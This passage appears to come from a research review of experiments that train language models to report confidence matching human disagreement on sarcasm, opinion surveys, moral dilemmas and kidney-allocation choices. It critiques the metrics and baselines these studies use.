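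| Offensiveness | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

DPUA also predicted the majority label slightly more accurately than label-only training did. Adding rationales and confidence to the training examples reduced the gap more than the special weights and rewards did. With the additions alone, the gaps were 0.16, 0.16 and 0.17.

So a developer can train a model to report confidence that follows human disagreement, at least on the kind of text it trained on. The correlation slightly overstates how well this works, because much of it comes from picking the majority's label. A model that did this could still have a fairly high correlation if it gave the same confidence every time.

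### Moving to a new task

Lu and colleagues then tested the trained models on a different task, without further training.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Average gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Sarcasm | 48.5% → 74.9% | 0.423 → 0.265 | 0.344 → 0.348 |
| Sentiment | Sarcasm | 48.5% → 56.3% | 0.423 → 0.301 | 0.344 → 0.356 |
| Sarcasm | Offensiveness | 67.5% → 76.4% | 0.269 → 0.228 | 0.577 → 0.532 |
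| Sentiment | Offensiveness | 67.5% → 71.1% | 0.269 → 0.244 | 0.577 → 0.599 |

(The first number in each pair is the untrained model's.)

They conclude that DPUA captures transferable patterns of uncertainty. The smaller gaps seem to support this, but the correlations barely changed, and one fell. When trained on the task itself, the model reached correlations of 0.70 on sarcasm and 0.75 on offensiveness.

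The gap can shrink for reasons unrelated to disagreement. After training on offensiveness labels alone, which don't show how people split, the gap on sarcasm had already fallen to 0.297. That drop is about four fifths of DPUA's improvement.

Part of the explanation may be that both datasets contain mostly negative labels. The majority label was "not sarcastic" for 75% of the replies and "not offensive" for 69% of the posts. The untrained model's accuracy on sarcasm was below 50%, and training on offensiveness raised it to roughly the accuracy of always answering "not sarcastic". The model didn't always give that answer, but a general shift towards "no" would have improved its accuracy.

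A model can get a small average gap by always giving the same answer. The average agreement score on sarcasm was 0.76. Suppose it was 0.60 for half of the texts and 0.92 for the other half. A model that ignored the text and always answered "not sarcastic" with 70% confidence would have an average gap of 0.16 on texts with that majority label and 0.46 on the others, or about 0.24 overall. That is smaller than DPUA's 0.265. The exact figure depends on how agreement is spread, but a smaller gap on a new task is weak evidence of transfer.

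This result is discouraging for transfer from facts to morals. DPUA trained directly on human disagreement, and the new task had a similar format and also concerned how people read short texts. If so little transferred, training on trivia seems unlikely to teach a model which moral questions divide people. However, the evidence comes from only one 8-billion-parameter model and applies only to the agreement standard. Factual training might still help a model notice when its own reasoning is unreliable.

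### Training on opinion surveys

Training on survey data seems to generalize further. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a very small Llama model (1 billion parameters) on about a thousand questions from American opinion surveys. The training used the same kind of loss as text prediction, with the share of people who chose each answer as the target.

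Training reduced the average distance from the human answers on new questions from 0.22 to 0.13. This measure accounts for how far apart two answers are on the scale. Dividing the untrained model's scores by a single temperature, which softens every answer equally, reduced the distance to 0.17, so it achieved roughly half the reduction that training did.

Jo also trained on one topic at a time, such as religion or the environment, and tested on the others. The distance shrank in all but one combination. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) reports better forecasts for countries and questions left out of training. These findings are more encouraging than the DPUA results, but survey topics overlap considerably, and some of the improvement on other topics may again come from softening.

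Jo's study also includes a rare test of the opposite direction, whether training on opinions affects answers to factual questions. After training on opinion surveys, the model was less certain and less accurate on nearly all of the 15 MMLU subjects that Jo plots. Jo suspects that training on answer letters confused the model about answer letters in general. A second model, trained to guess how 100 people had answered questions from the quiz show *Family Feud*, became more certain and more accurate on the same test. Jo didn't compare confidence with accuracy, so neither result shows whether calibration improved. But if both kinds of training had only adjusted a general level of doubt, the two models would probably have changed in the same direction.

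### Moral dilemmas from Reddit

Researchers have also trained models on people's answers to moral questions. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity* (2024), they trained three small open models and compared the models' token probabilities with people's answers before and after training. They used two datasets from an earlier project called Scruples. In "Dilemmas", crowd workers chose the less ethical of two acts. "Anecdotes" contains conflicts from the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva also used.

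Their main measure is cross-entropy, which is also the loss used in text prediction. Lower is better, and a model that always answers 50/50 scores $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ whatever people think.

| Model | Dilemmas, before | Dilemmas, after | Anecdotes, before | Anecdotes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr (7B) | 0.732 | 0.699 | 0.697 | 0.650 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.709 | 0.700 | 0.670 | 0.665 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.743 | 0.684 | 0.853 | 0.601 |
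| Always 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

All the scores improved, but on the dilemmas two of the three trained models still did worse than if they had always answered 50/50, and the third did barely better. The models could have achieved nearly all of this improvement by becoming less sure of everything. A second measure of fit to the human answers also improved, by between 5% and 32%, but that doesn't show whether the models learned which dilemmas divide people.

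A loss near 0.69 isn't necessarily bad. If people split 60/40 on every dilemma, even a perfect forecast would score 0.67. If they split 80/20, a perfect forecast would score 0.50, and the trained models would be doing much worse than that. In one example, people split 80/20, and three of the untrained models favoured the minority's answer, two of them with at least 94% confidence.

The results on the anecdotes look more promising, especially for Llama, but 50/50 may be too easy a baseline. If 70% of all votes went to "not in the wrong", a model that gave that answer 70% whatever the anecdote would have a cross-entropy of 0.61. The study also reports that BERT and RoBERTa, much older and smaller models that the Scruples researchers had already trained on these datasets, had better cross-entropy than the newly trained models.

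### Learning when to flip a coin

Dickerson and colleagues tried to teach models indecision directly. They used the kidney decisions of 132 people, each of whom had judged 40 pairs of patients. They trained four open models on 30 of each person's decisions and tested them on the remaining ten. In one version, people and models could also choose to flip a coin.

| Model | Correct predictions with coin flip allowed, before | After |
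|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 40.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 45.9% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3 (14B) | 45.2% | 65.8% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 41.4% | 56.4% |

Before training, none of the models ever chose to flip a coin. Afterwards they did so fairly often, but more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning increases indecision without teaching models when it is appropriate.

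These numbers may make the models look worse than they are. The training examples describe the patients but not the person deciding, and some people are more willing than others to flip a coin. If 30% of people flip a coin in a given case and a model also does so 30% of the time, the model matches the population exactly, but 70% of its coin flips will be for people who picked a patient, and it will miss 70% of the people who flipped. A simple decision tree trained on the same data was right only 64.4% of the time, so Qwen3 may have been near the limit of what anyone could predict.

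Dickerson and colleagues suggest training on the distribution of people's choices instead of single decisions. In principle, next-token training on many people's decisions already does this, since its loss is lowest when the model's probability of "flip a coin" equals the share of people who chose it. A fairer test would compare the two in each case. If they rise and fall together, the model has learned when people hesitate, even though it can't predict which people will.

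### Coherence instead of people

Human answers are expensive to collect, and they may be wrong. Alizadeh and colleagues wanted to find out whether a base model could supply its own moral labels. They used an existing algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization, which starts with a few randomly labelled examples, such as the claim that it is polite to quit a job without notice, marked true or false. It then adds and revises labels one by one, mostly keeping changes that raise the total

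$$\sum_i \log P(\text{label}_i \mid \text{claim}_i, \text{all other labels}),$$

while it removes contradictions, such as "A is better than B" alongside "B is better than A". The model can then train on the finished labels.

On everyday moral judgments from ETHICS, this training raised accuracy from 65% to 86% for Llama 3.1 (8B) and from 67% to 96% for Mistral (7B). Judgments about which of two outcomes is more pleasant improved less, from 52% to 60% for the same Llama model. In a separate test of whether models affirm the same human rights for different groups, the error rate fell from 12% to 4%.

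Alizadeh and colleagues didn't measure confidence, and there is reason to think their method would make a model's confidence less fitting on contested questions. A label that the model predicts with 99% probability adds −0.01 to the total, and one that it predicts with 60% adds −0.51, so the search favours sets of labels that the model can predict confidently. The method also labels every claim either true or false. If the model leans 60/40 on euthanasia, the training example will have the same form as the one for torture, and training will reward certainty on both. The benchmark couldn't have revealed this problem, because its creators discarded ambiguous items.

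A developer could use coherence to train confidence more directly. If $p$ is a model's confidence that an act is wrong and $p'$ its confidence that the act is not wrong, a penalty of $(p + p' - 1)^2$ would discourage totals like 120%. This would fix a defect without requiring the developer to judge the act. But a model could avoid the penalty by always answering 50% to both, or 99% to one and 1% to the other, so the developer would have to combine it with another training signal.

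### Good arguments and chosen theories

Another idea is to reward good reasoning in the hope that good judgment will follow. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Google model, Gemma 4 (4B), on 156 dilemmas from nineteenth-century novels. Another model formalized the two duties in each dilemma, and a logic solver checked that the formalized duties could not both be met. Gemma wrote eight arguments at a time from an assigned viewpoint, such as utilitarianism, and then judged them by comparing every pair in both orders. Arguments that won more comparisons earned a higher reward.

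| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places (ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Hedged or indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and more consistent, but its judgment didn't improve. It used "must" and "should" much more often in its arguments, apparently because the judge favoured arguments containing these words. Someone who measured confidence by repeating questions in both orders would conclude that the model had good reason to be more confident, when all that had clearly changed was how firmly it answered.

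The pattern may not be general, since De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained one small model, once per configuration. But two variants of the training also made verdicts more consistent without reducing the tendency to side with the narrator.

*Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (2026) tested whether moral questions call for training that preserves a variety of good answers. It found that such training had no advantage on MoReBench over methods that simply maximize reward. MoReBench scores reasoning, however, so the result is only weak evidence about confidence.

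A developer can also choose a moral theory and use its verdicts as the answer key. *MoralReason* (2025) trained models to decide according to a selected framework and reports that the training generalized to new scenarios. The developer could then score confidence much as on factual questions, by asking how sure the model is that utilitarianism, for example, forbids an act and checking the answer. This does not settle how much credence each theory deserves. Szabo and Modgil describe how to adjust such credences to the situation, but in their framework people supply the starting values.

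### Training on facts, testing on morals

None of these experiments tests whether factual calibration transfers to moral confidence, because they all train on opinions, moral judgments or human readings of a text. The direct test would be to train a model's calibration on facts alone and then measure its moral confidence. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, based on searches of the preprint literature.

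Studies of calibration training test whether it transfers to new tasks, but those tasks have answer keys. Damani and colleagues repeated their experiment with a second model, OLMo 2 (7B). On unfamiliar tasks, its expected calibration error was 0.20 after calibration training, compared with 0.48 after ordinary reward training. Its confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better (an AUROC of 0.65 against 0.53). *CalibraRL* (2026) trained models on one question-answering dataset and tested them on two others. Meyer and colleagues, who studied confidence without training models, explicitly exclude subjective advice.

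Anyone who already has such models could easily run the missing experiment by asking them some moral questions. The experiment needs a good control, because if factual training lowers a model's confidence about euthanasia from 95% to 80%, it may have made the model less sure of everything. Researchers could create this control by applying a single temperature to the original model so that its average confidence on facts matches the trained model's. If the trained model were less sure than the control about euthanasia, but just as sure that kicking a dog for fun is wrong, something more useful than general caution would have carried over.

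It is hard to predict whether training a model to be calibrated about facts will also make its moral confidence more fitting. The training may teach the model to notice signs that its answer is unreliable, such as considerations that point in different directions, which are common in moral dilemmas. But the signs of a badly remembered date may have nothing in common with the signs of a hard moral choice.

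### Copying the majority

Training a model on the share of people who give each answer teaches it to copy the public in both its answers and its confidence. DPUA, for example, rewards a model for choosing the majority's label and for having confidence equal to the majority's share. If it were applied to ethics in the slaveholding society described earlier, it would teach a model to call slavery permissible with 90% confidence, and that result would count as a success. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that models' recommendations were much more uniform than people's when people disagreed, but it leaves open how models should ideally behave in such cases.

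The danger is smaller if the model reports both the share of people who would agree and its own confidence. The first number is an ordinary forecast, which developers can train using survey data. A model could then say that about 60% of Americans consider an act wrong and that it is 85% confident they are right. Developers still couldn't score the second number on contested questions, but they could check that it is coherent and that it is high when a moral claim is beyond serious doubt.

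*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* recommends teaching models to respond to pressure by accepting helpful corrections and resisting misleading ones. But on moral questions, someone first has to decide which corrections are helpful, and if the majority decides, the model learns to defer to the majority.

### Learning to sound uncertain

A model can also learn to express doubt without getting better at telling hard questions from easy ones. DPUA's instructions call for rationales that discuss possible disagreement, preferably with words such as "although" and "however". Human raters gave the model's rationales 3.99 out of 5 for awareness of uncertainty after training, up from 2.85. But they were rating the text, and a model can write "some may disagree" about any question, however easy. Meyer and colleagues similarly note that the percentages a model states may be learned rhetoric and not reflect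 its internal uncertainty.

Making a model less confident on every question can even improve its score. Suppose 95% of people agree on half the questions and 60% agree on the other half, and a model always sides with the majority with 95% confidence. The average squared gap between its confidence and the level of agreement is 0.061. If training lowers its confidence to 77.5% on every question, that average falls to 0.031, but users still can't tell which questions are contested, and the model is now too unsure about the clear ones.

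There is some evidence of this side effect. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also showed the untrained model four chosen examples instead of training it. Its advice became more direct and its verdicts more consistent, but it called 32 of 587 clear moral scenarios irresolvable, up from 5. That is still only about 5%, but the scenarios involve choices like whether to run over a pedestrian.

Tests of moral training should report a model's confidence on settled and contested questions separately, and check whether the doubt it expresses affects what it does. A model that has learned only the wording of doubt might tell a hospital that the choice between two patients is extremely close, but never ask for more information or choose a coin flip when it has the option.
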